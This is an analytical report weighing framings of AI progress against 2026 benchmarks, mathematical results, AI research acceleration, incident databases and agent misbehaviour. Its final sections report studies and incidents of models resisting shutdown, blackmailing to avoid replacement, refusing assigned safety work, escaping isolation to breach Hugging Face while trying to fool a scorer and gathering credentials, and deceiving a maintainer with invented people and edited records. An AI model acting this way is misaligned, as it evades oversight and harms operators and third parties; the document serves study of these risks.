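Scores on individual benchmarks have changed much more abruptly. The ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026. At the time, people could solve every environment and frontier models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% with the standard test setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Scores on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, took about 18 months to rise from 3% to 95.8%.

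Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 1% to 70% in eight months, but there is no trend from before March 2026 to show whether this was a jump. Designers of new benchmarks also look for tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero, and any steady improvement in the underlying skill will later appear as a steep climb.

The rise on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, was less abrupt. The best score was 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The increase averaged about three percentage points a month, and part of it came from letting the model use tools.

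How much progress on FrontierMath sped up depends on the measure. Models solved under 2% of its problems at its launch in November 2024, 40.7% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In percentage points, the pace doubled from about three a month to about six. But percentage points understate gains near the top of the scale, where a rise from 90% to 94% removes two fifths of the remaining failures. The odds of solving a problem, meaning the ratio of solved to unsolved problems, reflect such gains better. They grew by about 31% a month in the first period and 42% in the second, which is a much smaller acceleration.

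Researchers had a similar dispute about earlier models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jason Wei and colleagues, 2022) described abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, that small models lacked and larger ones had. Performance stayed near chance as models grew, then rose sharply, so extending the curve from smaller models would not have predicted the rise. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the scoring had produced most of these apparent jumps. More than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities in one large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules. One of them, exact match, gives no credit for a sum with a single wrong digit. With partial credit for arithmetic, the same models' scores rose smoothly with size.

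The arithmetic behind this argument also applies to agents. Suppose an agent must get all 100 steps of a task right, and each new generation of models halves the error rate.

| Error rate per step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 2% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

The error rate falls at a regular pace, but someone who tested only the models with 4% and 0.5% error rates would see the success rate jump from 2% to 61%. The same assumptions explain why time horizons can grow smoothly while test scores rise sharply. The agent has an even chance of finishing about 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, and about 138 at 0.5%, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

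Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a sudden rise in scores need not reflect a sudden change inside the model, but the practical consequences can still be sudden. A customer gets no benefit from 99 correct steps if the hundredth deletes the database, and a cyberattack that almost works does no damage. People outside the laboratory could therefore experience a jump even though developers had measured steady improvement.

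### The mathematical results of 2026

Mathematics has an especially strict threshold for success, because one serious gap invalidates a proof. In 2026, AI met that threshold on problems that mathematicians had been unable to solve for decades.

| Problem | Result | How the work was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture: how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart | Disproved, May | An internal OpenAI model found the proof, and nine outside mathematicians verified it |
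| Jacobian conjecture: when certain algebraic maps can be reversed | Disproved in three or more dimensions, by July | People using the model Fable found a counterexample |
| Local smoothing conjecture: how sharply waves can focus | Proved, October | OpenAI's models found the proof, and a computer-checkable version followed the next day |
| Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture: limits on the advantage of quantum computers | Proved, November | A start-up's research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run |
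| Invariant subspace problem: whether certain infinite-dimensional operators always preserve some smaller space | Answered in the negative, December | An internal Anthropic model found the argument, and the company's researchers confirmed it |

The Riemann hypothesis, on the distribution of prime numbers, also has a proof as of November 2026, produced with AI.

In at least three of these cases, the model found the argument, which is the part of the work mathematicians value most. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* and the Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* describe systems that produced complete proofs. People built those systems and later studied the results. Human guidance may have played a larger part in the Jacobian counterexample. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture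 counterexample* that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it. Lists of successes omit failed attempts, so they don't give a success rate.

These results are the best candidate for a jump in the record. The Kakeya conjecture concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians settled it in three dimensions only in 2025, and the local smoothing proof implies it in every dimension. But AI had no earlier series of solved major problems, so we can't calculate how many years of progress these results represent. The unit distance conjecture had stood since 1946, but those 80 years don't measure AI progress, because for nearly all of that time no AI was capable of attempting it.

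A result can also surprise people without being a jump. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for a result of this kind, which was almost three decades too late. They could have made the same error by misreading a smooth trend. FrontierMath scores had been rising quickly for a year before the first of these proofs, and a model that improves steadily at hard exercises may begin to solve open problems without any break in the trend.

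No framing clearly predicted it. The joint essay by the *AI 2027* and normal-technology camps predicted the opposite, MIRI's range of dates was too wide to count as a prediction, and the general-purpose and nuclear framings contain nothing specific about mathematics.

Epoch AI looked for faster progress on several measures of AI capability and found it on three, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in both fields automatically, which makes these fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for correct answers. The results support reinforcement learning as an explanation for the faster progress, and this explanation fits several framings. Progress may have sped up less on tasks that computers can't check automatically.

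METR's newest tests also suggest that models are weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design AI evaluations it could use, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But judgement is improving too. METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, Faisal reports, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. There are too few of these tasks to show how fast the gap is closing.

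### Forecasting and persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting or persuasion. Both skills depend heavily on judgement, so these predictions test more than another benchmark would.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares models with people on ForecastBench, a set of questions about events that have not happened yet, so no model can have seen the answers in training. Forecasts are graded by Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported a score of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. It estimated that if models kept improving at the same rate, they would match superforecasters in about November 2026, with a range of December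 2025 to January 2028.

AI would have to clearly beat trained humans, not just match them, to refute the prediction. The prediction covers geopolitical events, but many ForecastBench questions are about prices, weather and other data series, where a program that extends trends has an advantage. A fairer test would use questions about wars, elections and treaties, and limit the human teams to the simple tools that Narayanan and Kapoor specified.

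The evidence counts more heavily against the prediction about persuasion. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues paid people for correct answers on an online quiz. During the quiz, a persuader argued by chat for a particular answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. The persuader was either Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid a bonus for succeeding. The model convinced more people than the human persuaders did, including when it argued for wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less money.

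That comes close to persuading people to act against their own interest, and the model is far less capable than those of 2026. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, though, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive but no professional training, and Narayanan and Kapoor specified trained humans. The stakes were also small. People who change a quiz answer believe the new one is correct, and they have much less reason to be suspicious than people whom a chatbot urges to empty a savings account. An experiment with professional salespeople or negotiators would be more decisive, though researchers could not ethically raise the stakes very far. As an illustration, suppose a person who shares Narayanan and Kapoor's view gave this quiz result a probability of 0.3 and a person who expects superhuman persuasion gave it 0.8. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.7 to 1 against the normal-technology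 view on this point, but it would have little bearing on diffusion, the centre of their theory.

### AI that speeds up AI research

The leap that Hendrycks and Khoja predict would begin with AI research, so the pace of that research should give the earliest warning. The companies' accounts disagree. In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

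In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities and faster releases (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). The company had released four Gemini 4 models in about five weeks. His claim and the October finding may describe different things. Kavukcuoglu meant AI that helps people design, train and debug the next models, and *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) notes that he did not claim the process runs on its own. By Amdahl's law, such help may barely change the overall rate of progress. The October finding is better evidence about speed because it rests on a measured trend.

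OpenAI's account falls between them. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's staff were writing more code and running more experiments, but the company expected overall progress to rise less than those counts, and people still set priorities and judged results. The agents' performance is uneven. Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but they failed 75% of complex coding tasks in one specialised area, according to November figures in Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). The 46% success rate implies a 50% horizon of perhaps three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27. Tasks from daily work depend on context and have less clear goals than METR's.

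Controlled experiments don't rely on the companies' impressions, but they have become harder to run. METR found that AI models from early 2025 slowed experienced software developers down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that newer models speed developers up, but the trial can no longer measure by how much. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they did not want to work without AI. AI would have helped most in those cases, so the raw results understate its effect.

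METR then ran a study in which all participants could use AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned them to Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to make a training script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a small pilot with a single task, chosen partly because a computer can score it. It compared two models, so the gain over working without AI would presumably be larger. The gain for a whole research project could be much smaller.

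The strongest evidence for acceleration is METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The company defines this as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause of the increase. Cotra works at METR but had not seen the unredacted report. Outsiders can check little of the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

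The public record alone gives weaker evidence of acceleration. Mowshowitz, who accepts the estimate, concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single step up with Anthropic's Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. A sustained acceleration appears only when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. METR's time horizons for public models don't clearly show one either. On the January 2026 task set, the horizon of models released since 2024 had doubled every 2.9 months (89 days), which is faster than the 3.6 months METR now estimates. The task sets differ, so this doesn't prove a slowdown, but if research has doubled in speed, released models should eventually improve faster too.

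Even if METR is right about Anthropic, doubling the earlier speed is far from a leap, since it only fits two years of progress into one. Progress would have to keep accelerating for some time to resemble the jump in explosive power that came with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's prediction also remains untested, because people still direct the research at every leading company. The automated AI researcher that OpenAI aims to have by March 2028 could provide the first test, if people let it work without direction.

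## What recorded AI incidents look like

More capable AI can also do more harm, so incidents are another way to test the analogies. The useful questions are how often incidents happen, how bad the worst ones are, who starts them, whether investigators can trace the cause, and whether incident rates fall as people learn.

### The pattern each framing predicts

Narayanan and Kapoor have written more about ordinary harm than supporters of the other framings have. In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they expect the main dangers to come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Because harm is easier to trace to a product in transport than on social media, rates of harm should fall in uses of AI that resemble transport and stay high in uses that resemble social media.

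Most of the other patterns are inferences. If AI resembles a nuclear weapon or a hazard that needs inspectors, serious events are too rare for people to learn much by practice. If it resembles a new species, a falling incident rate might only mean better concealment.

| | Normal technology | General-purpose technology | Nuclear weapon or inspected hazard | Nuclear power industry | New species |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
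| Frequency | Rises with use | Rises with use, in most sectors | Very low | Low | Ordinary failures, plus more acts by agents as they improve |
| Worst case | Serious harm to a firm or sector | No limit implied | Global catastrophe | Serious local accident | Permanent loss of human control |
| Who starts it | Users and deployers | Users and deployers | States, or developers who lose control | Operators | The system |
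| Traceable cause | In some sectors | In some sectors | Disputed between rivals | Usually | Hard to establish |
| Falling rates | Where people can trace the cause | As firms gain experience | Little chance to learn | After investigations | Visible failures may fall while hidden ones grow |

### Three collections of incidents

The AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, accepts submissions from the public. Human editors check how far AI was involved and combine reports of the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the database as its main source because its records are stable, but notes that the manual work is slow and favours prominent cases reported in English.

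The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs an automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. It draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Language models then classify AI-related events as incidents if harm occurred, hazards if harm could plausibly occur, or unrelated news.

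The *AI Incident Tracker*, part of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) AI Risk Repository, uses a language model to classify entries in the AI Incident Database and collects no cases of its own. The model records whether a person or an AI system caused the harm, whether anyone intended it and what type of risk it involved. The tracker also rates ten kinds of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic).

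| Year | Incidents in the AI Incident Database |
|---|---|
| 2020 | Under 100 |
| 2021 | Under 100 |
| 2022 | About 100 |
| 2023 | 149 |
| 2024 | 233 |
| 2025 | 362 |

Stanford HAI gives the last two figures. The 2023 figure follows from the 56.4% increase in 2024 that RockCyber quotes from the previous year's index. *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026), published in TIME, reports growth of about 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, and the 2022 estimate follows from that rate. All these figures can change because editors keep adding old cases. TechRound reported 346 incidents for 2025, not 362.

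The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists many more incidents, with a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. By mid-September 2026 it contained about 17,600 incidents and hazards.

The best breakdown by type for 2026 covers the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them as follows.

| Type | New entries |
|---|---|
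| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 |
| Political influence | 25 |
| Errors in court filings, journalism and official documents | 19 |
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, delusion or violence | 11 |
| AI agents and cybersecurity | 11 |
| Automated decisions by institutions, and civil rights | 8 |
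| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 |

According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, the share of incidents that someone caused on purpose rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to systems that lacked capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for about half of all reports.

Severity is harder to summarise. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository, only one incident has scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, while harm from toxic and malicious content has become more severe over seven years. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) treats the scores as rankings. A 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, so an average score would mean little.

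### Why raw counts mislead

Journalists write more about AI than they used to, and Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth that this explains part of the rise in recorded incidents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes an opposite bias that may grow with time, in which individual failures stop being news once AI becomes routine. The trend also depends on the baseline, since incidents and hazards in the OECD's monitor have increased in number but fallen as a share of all AI news.

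Self-driving cars allow a direct check on press-based counts, because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database recorded between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state. The correlation between the two series was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The database had no incidents in more than half of the months, although companies reported at least one collision every month.

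Editors' choices also affect the figures. Reports of manipulated media around Kosovo's 2026 election led Atherton to search earlier local coverage, which produced a cluster of Kosovo entries. He warns against using such clusters to measure how often harm occurs.

Duplicates mainly affect the OECD's monitor. It adds articles to an event for only four days, so later articles are likely to become separate events. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general reports. The monitor also counts warnings. In September 2026 it listed AI executives' call to slow development as a hazard, apparently twice.

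The AI Incident Database has the reverse problem because a single entry for a fraud ring can represent thousands of victims, according to its roundup for February and March (AI Incident Database, 2025).

Many events never become public. European law requires providers of certain AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. California's law also doesn't require publication, and it covers only a few frontier developers and the most serious events. If a bank finds that its model has wrongly refused loans and quietly fixes it, neither database will include the case. Slow harms are also easy to miss. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a single event that anyone would report.

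### When the count rises and the rate falls

Even a perfect count of incidents would not show whether AI was becoming more dangerous, because the number of users has also grown. Mengesha and colleagues estimated both incidents and users for Americans who talked to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. OpenAI had said that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and they applied that share to all major chatbots. They then used OpenAI's test results to estimate how often the chatbot responded badly.

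| | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times |
| Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times |
| Failures per 100 such conversations | 60 | 33 | 0.56 times |

The number of failures rose by two thirds, but the rate fell by almost half. The rate per user fell by the same proportion, because the calculation assumes a constant share of users have such conversations.

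Annual totals also hide how quickly the rate changed. In January 2024 about 34 million Americans used chatbots each week, and the failure rate was about 60%:

34 million × 0.0015 × 0.60 ≈ 31,000 failures a week

By December 2025 there were about 243 million weekly users, but newer models had reduced the failure rate to about 8%:

243 million × 0.0015 × 0.08 ≈ 29,000 failures a week

On these assumptions, the weekly number of failures was slightly lower than two years earlier, although seven times as many people were using chatbots.

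The estimates are rough. OpenAI measured the failure rates itself, on deliberately challenging conversations, so the absolute numbers are probably too high. Other chatbots may have improved less than ChatGPT. After allowing for some of this uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues gave a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation had fallen, and a 10% probability that both had grown. In the remaining cases they could not tell.

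### The main kinds of harm

Fraud is the largest category of deliberate misuse. In 2025, for example, scammers used a deepfake (a realistic AI-generated imitation) of Canadian prime minister Mark Carney to target an elderly person in Ontario in a cryptocurrency scam involving nearly $1 million. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI developers can do little to prevent such crimes, because a model cannot distinguish a marketer's request for a persuasive email from a thief's. They would rely on email filters, browser warnings and staff training instead.

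Sexual deepfakes are easier to curb when one company controls the tool that makes them. An update in late December 2025 let users of the chatbot Grok sexualise photographs of real women and children. By one estimate that Booth cites, Grok was producing 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked it, and its developer restricted image generation and editing within weeks. No company can restrict a free program in this way once anonymous users have copied it. Abraham and colleagues found that deepfake incidents of all kinds rose in March 2022 and stayed at the higher level for the remaining 43 months of their data, even after adjusting for press attention and the availability of tools. They had to estimate availability from the popularity of software projects on GitHub, which is a weak guide to how many people used them.

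Harm to chatbot users is less common in the databases but often severe. One entry concerns a California man who attempted suicide in March 2025 after OpenAI's GPT-4o allegedly reinforced his delusions. Cause is hard to establish in such cases because a person who is already ill may seek out a chatbot, which may make the illness worse.

Errors in automated decisions can take years to become known. Police in Maryland allegedly relied on a facial recognition lead when they wrongfully arrested a woman in June 2021, but the case did not enter the AI Incident Database until 2026. Other errors affect many people at once. In July 2026 the messaging service Discord reportedly banned more than 8,000 users after its moderation system misjudged harmless images.

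Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and said good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them.

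Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, Nippon.com reported in *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That is about 52 a day, up from fewer than seven in the spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, though nobody has published an exact share. According to Newsweek, the FBI warned on 5 December that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

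Growth in the number of users can explain the chatbot figures but not these, because the number of Japanese organisations that could suffer a breach hardly changed between spring and October. The risk to each organisation therefore increased, unless organisations had become much more willing to report breaches.

The most serious case comes from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released its findings.

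Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a June interview that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

These accounts may be compatible. Software can work as designed on old data while its speed leaves officers too little time to notice that a building has become a school. If that happened, a human approved the strike, but AI still contributed to the deaths. The AI Incident Database lists the strike as one in which a "purportedly AI-enabled" system was "reportedly implicated".

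### Expected and unexpected harms

Many people predicted that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* in 2025 that this had not happened. The AI Incident Database's editors were less sure, arguing that same year that a single fake seldom changes an election, but thousands can gradually make it harder for voters to know what to believe. Of the 148 entries from May to July 2026, 25 involved political content. Those entries document attempts and don't measure whether anyone voted differently.

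Few people foresaw that chatbots would reinforce users' delusions, which the press called "AI psychosis". This is partly due to sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. Narayanan and Kapoor take both surprises as evidence that a technology's social effects are hard to predict from the technology alone. That fits their view, but they wrote it after the fact, and none of the framings had predicted either outcome.

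### How well each framing fits

The record fits the normal-technology framing best. People start most of the recorded harm, usually for familiar reasons such as money, sex or politics. Learning from incidents has also been uneven, as Narayanan and Kapoor's comparison of transport with social media implies. Uber suspended its tests immediately after one of its self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018, while deepfakes have continued at a high level. The evidence that self-driving cars became safer is weaker, because the fall in incidents per million miles that Abraham and colleagues found between late 2020 and late 2024 was not statistically significant.

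The cyberattacks are the most serious challenge to the framing. Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to help defenders at least as much as attackers, provided the existing balance held. The NCSC's assessment supports their preference for ordinary defences, but many organisations evidently lacked those defences in autumn 2026. If breaches stay at October's level through 2027, after organisations have had time to respond, that would be strong evidence against this part of their view.

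AI incidents have occurred in courts, hospitals and schools and on roads, as one would expect of a general-purpose technology. They do little to distinguish that view from the view of AI as a normal technology, since both predict more incidents as use grows. The record fits the nuclear power analogy less well, because that analogy predicts that a serious incident will cause a backlash against the whole technology. Individual products have suffered a backlash, as Grok did in Malaysia and Indonesia, but business use of AI kept rising after the Minab strike. That strike is an imperfect test because it was military and the software's role is disputed.

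The databases are poorly suited to testing the analogy between AI and a new species. A video generator has no long-term goals, so a thousand fraudulent videos would not show what a capable agent would do. The relevant cases are the few in which a system acted against its operator's wishes, such as the intrusion into Hugging Face's servers.

As the earlier example of a 2% annual risk showed, the absence of a catastrophe is weak evidence against framings that predict rare but enormous events. Six quiet years are compatible with much higher risks too. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe were the same every year. The probability of six quiet years in a row would be:

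(1 − annual chance)⁶

The chance of getting through the six years from 2020 to 2025 without a catastrophe falls below 5%, the usual statistical threshold, only if the annual risk is above 39%. The record therefore rules out only annual risks higher than that, which hardly anyone has proposed. The relevant period may be even shorter, because the feared catastrophes mostly involve systems far more capable than those of 2020. If the danger began only with the models of 2026, it has existed for less than a year, and even an annual risk of 50% would leave at least an even chance of no catastrophe so far.

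## Whether AI systems behave like agents with interests of their own

Few recorded incidents involve an agent acting against its operators' wishes, but several serious ones came to light in 2026, and researchers have staged many more in laboratories. These cases can be used to check the new-species framing, which predicts that capable agents will resist shutdown, copy themselves or gather resources, conceal what they do, and behave better when they notice a test, and that they will do all of this more as they improve. People who hold this view wrote down most of these predictions, but did not specify when the behaviors would appear or how often.

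### Resistance to shutdown

Palisade Research, an American non-profit, ran the best-known experiment. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish gave models a series of simple mathematics problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early runs. Adding an instruction to allow the shutdown reduced this to 7 in 100. In later runs with other models, the highest rate of interference for any combination of model and wording was 97%.

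Models resisted more when the prompt mentioned their own survival. An agent that cared about surviving would do that, but so would a text predictor continuing a familiar story. Models also obeyed the instruction less often when it came from the operator than when it came from the user, which neither account predicts.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda, at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had conflicting instructions, one to finish the problems and one to allow the shutdown. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they specified which instruction took priority, and the models they tested complied. An agent that valued its own survival should still have resisted, so the result suggests that the models were trying too hard to finish their work. Whatever the reason, operators can't rely on an off switch that fails 7 times in 100.

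### Threats of replacement

Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic tested 16 models in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Each model handled email for a fictional company and learned from the messages that a manager planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict between the model's goal and the company's, the misconduct stopped. Telling models not to exploit personal affairs cut a 96% blackmail rate to 37%.

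Work from 2026 found much less misconduct in more ordinary settings. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research when placed as coding assistants inside an AI company. Some scenarios included a threat of replacement, and the models could not reliably tell the scenarios from real use. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, although two of the models, both from Anthropic, often openly refused to do the work.

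The blackmail scenario gave the model a motive, a secret to use and few alternatives, while the coding scenarios resembled ordinary work. That probably explains much of the difference, but the coding scenarios also used newer models and tested for sabotage rather than blackmail. The two studies suggest that threats of replacement can lead models to act harmfully, and that whether they do depends heavily on the setting.

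### Self-replication

Most evidence on AI systems copying themselves concerns their ability to do so. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, which covers 20 families of tasks that an AI system would need to master to spread on its own. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 families. Models still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. Researchers at Fudan University had reported in December 2024 that two open-weight models copied themselves in 50% and 90% of trials.

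In both studies the researchers asked the models to copy themselves, so neither shows that a model would do so for reasons of its own. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 had more freedom than those in any replication test, and OpenAI's post about the case doesn't describe any of them copying its own weights. It is unclear whether they could have reached the weights.

### What happened at Hugging Face

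The intrusion began while OpenAI was testing its own models' hacking ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one unreleased research model accounted for most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately and offline, but they set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

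No human directed any of this, and the agents chose the victim themselves, but OpenAI had prompted it in part by assigning them hacking tasks with weaker safeguards than its public products have. Some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board.

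In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined over a thousand transcripts at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents used the board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' written reasoning shows they recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical. They mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it into passing impossible tasks.

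Some of the agents' behavior is hard to explain as each agent pursuing its own task. Wijk and colleagues found agents that volunteered for experiments likely to make them fail, because the results would help the others, and some of these volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. OpenAI reports that certain agents stopped reasoning about their tasks and sought access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This is the closest the public record comes to the resource-gathering that instrumental convergence predicts. The volunteers, however, did the opposite of what one would expect from agents that put their own survival first.

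The group was also far from united. Agents interfered with each other's work, and some refused to take part after reading the board. One agent stopped because it judged the next step unauthorised, but went ahead after another agent wrote that it could.

Safeguards made a large difference. OpenAI later tested how readily a model compromises infrastructure during this kind of task, and found that the rate can fall more than 100-fold under the settings of its public ChatGPT product. It had not monitored the models' written reasoning during the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach, but calculated that its monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. Fortune (2026) reported that experts considered the case far from the worst misbehaviour that safety researchers worry about, partly because OpenAI had removed or reduced the guardrails.

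The normal-technology framing depends on ordinary safeguards being enough to stop such agents. Some of these safeguards failed, including the isolation that OpenAI had tested beforehand. Others were available but were switched off, which is the kind of mistake Narayanan and Kapoor would expect companies to learn from.

### The AISI incident and the replays

UK AISI found a similar problem in its own tests on 28 July 2026. It had given seven models a simulated network to break into, with open internet access and the developers' filters against cyber misuse turned off. Its *Incident Report* counts 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%).

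In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI doubts that this fully explains the behavior, because the agent sometimes acted the same way when it had what it needed.

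During the attack, Mythos 5 described its targets as simulated characters. If it had honestly mistaken a person for part of the exercise, the incident would point to confusing test design. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested that explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation. To the summary of earlier work that the agent continued from, they added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. It still attacked in every sample, even with all 16. Only adding a section that explicitly forbade the attack changed its behaviour much, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

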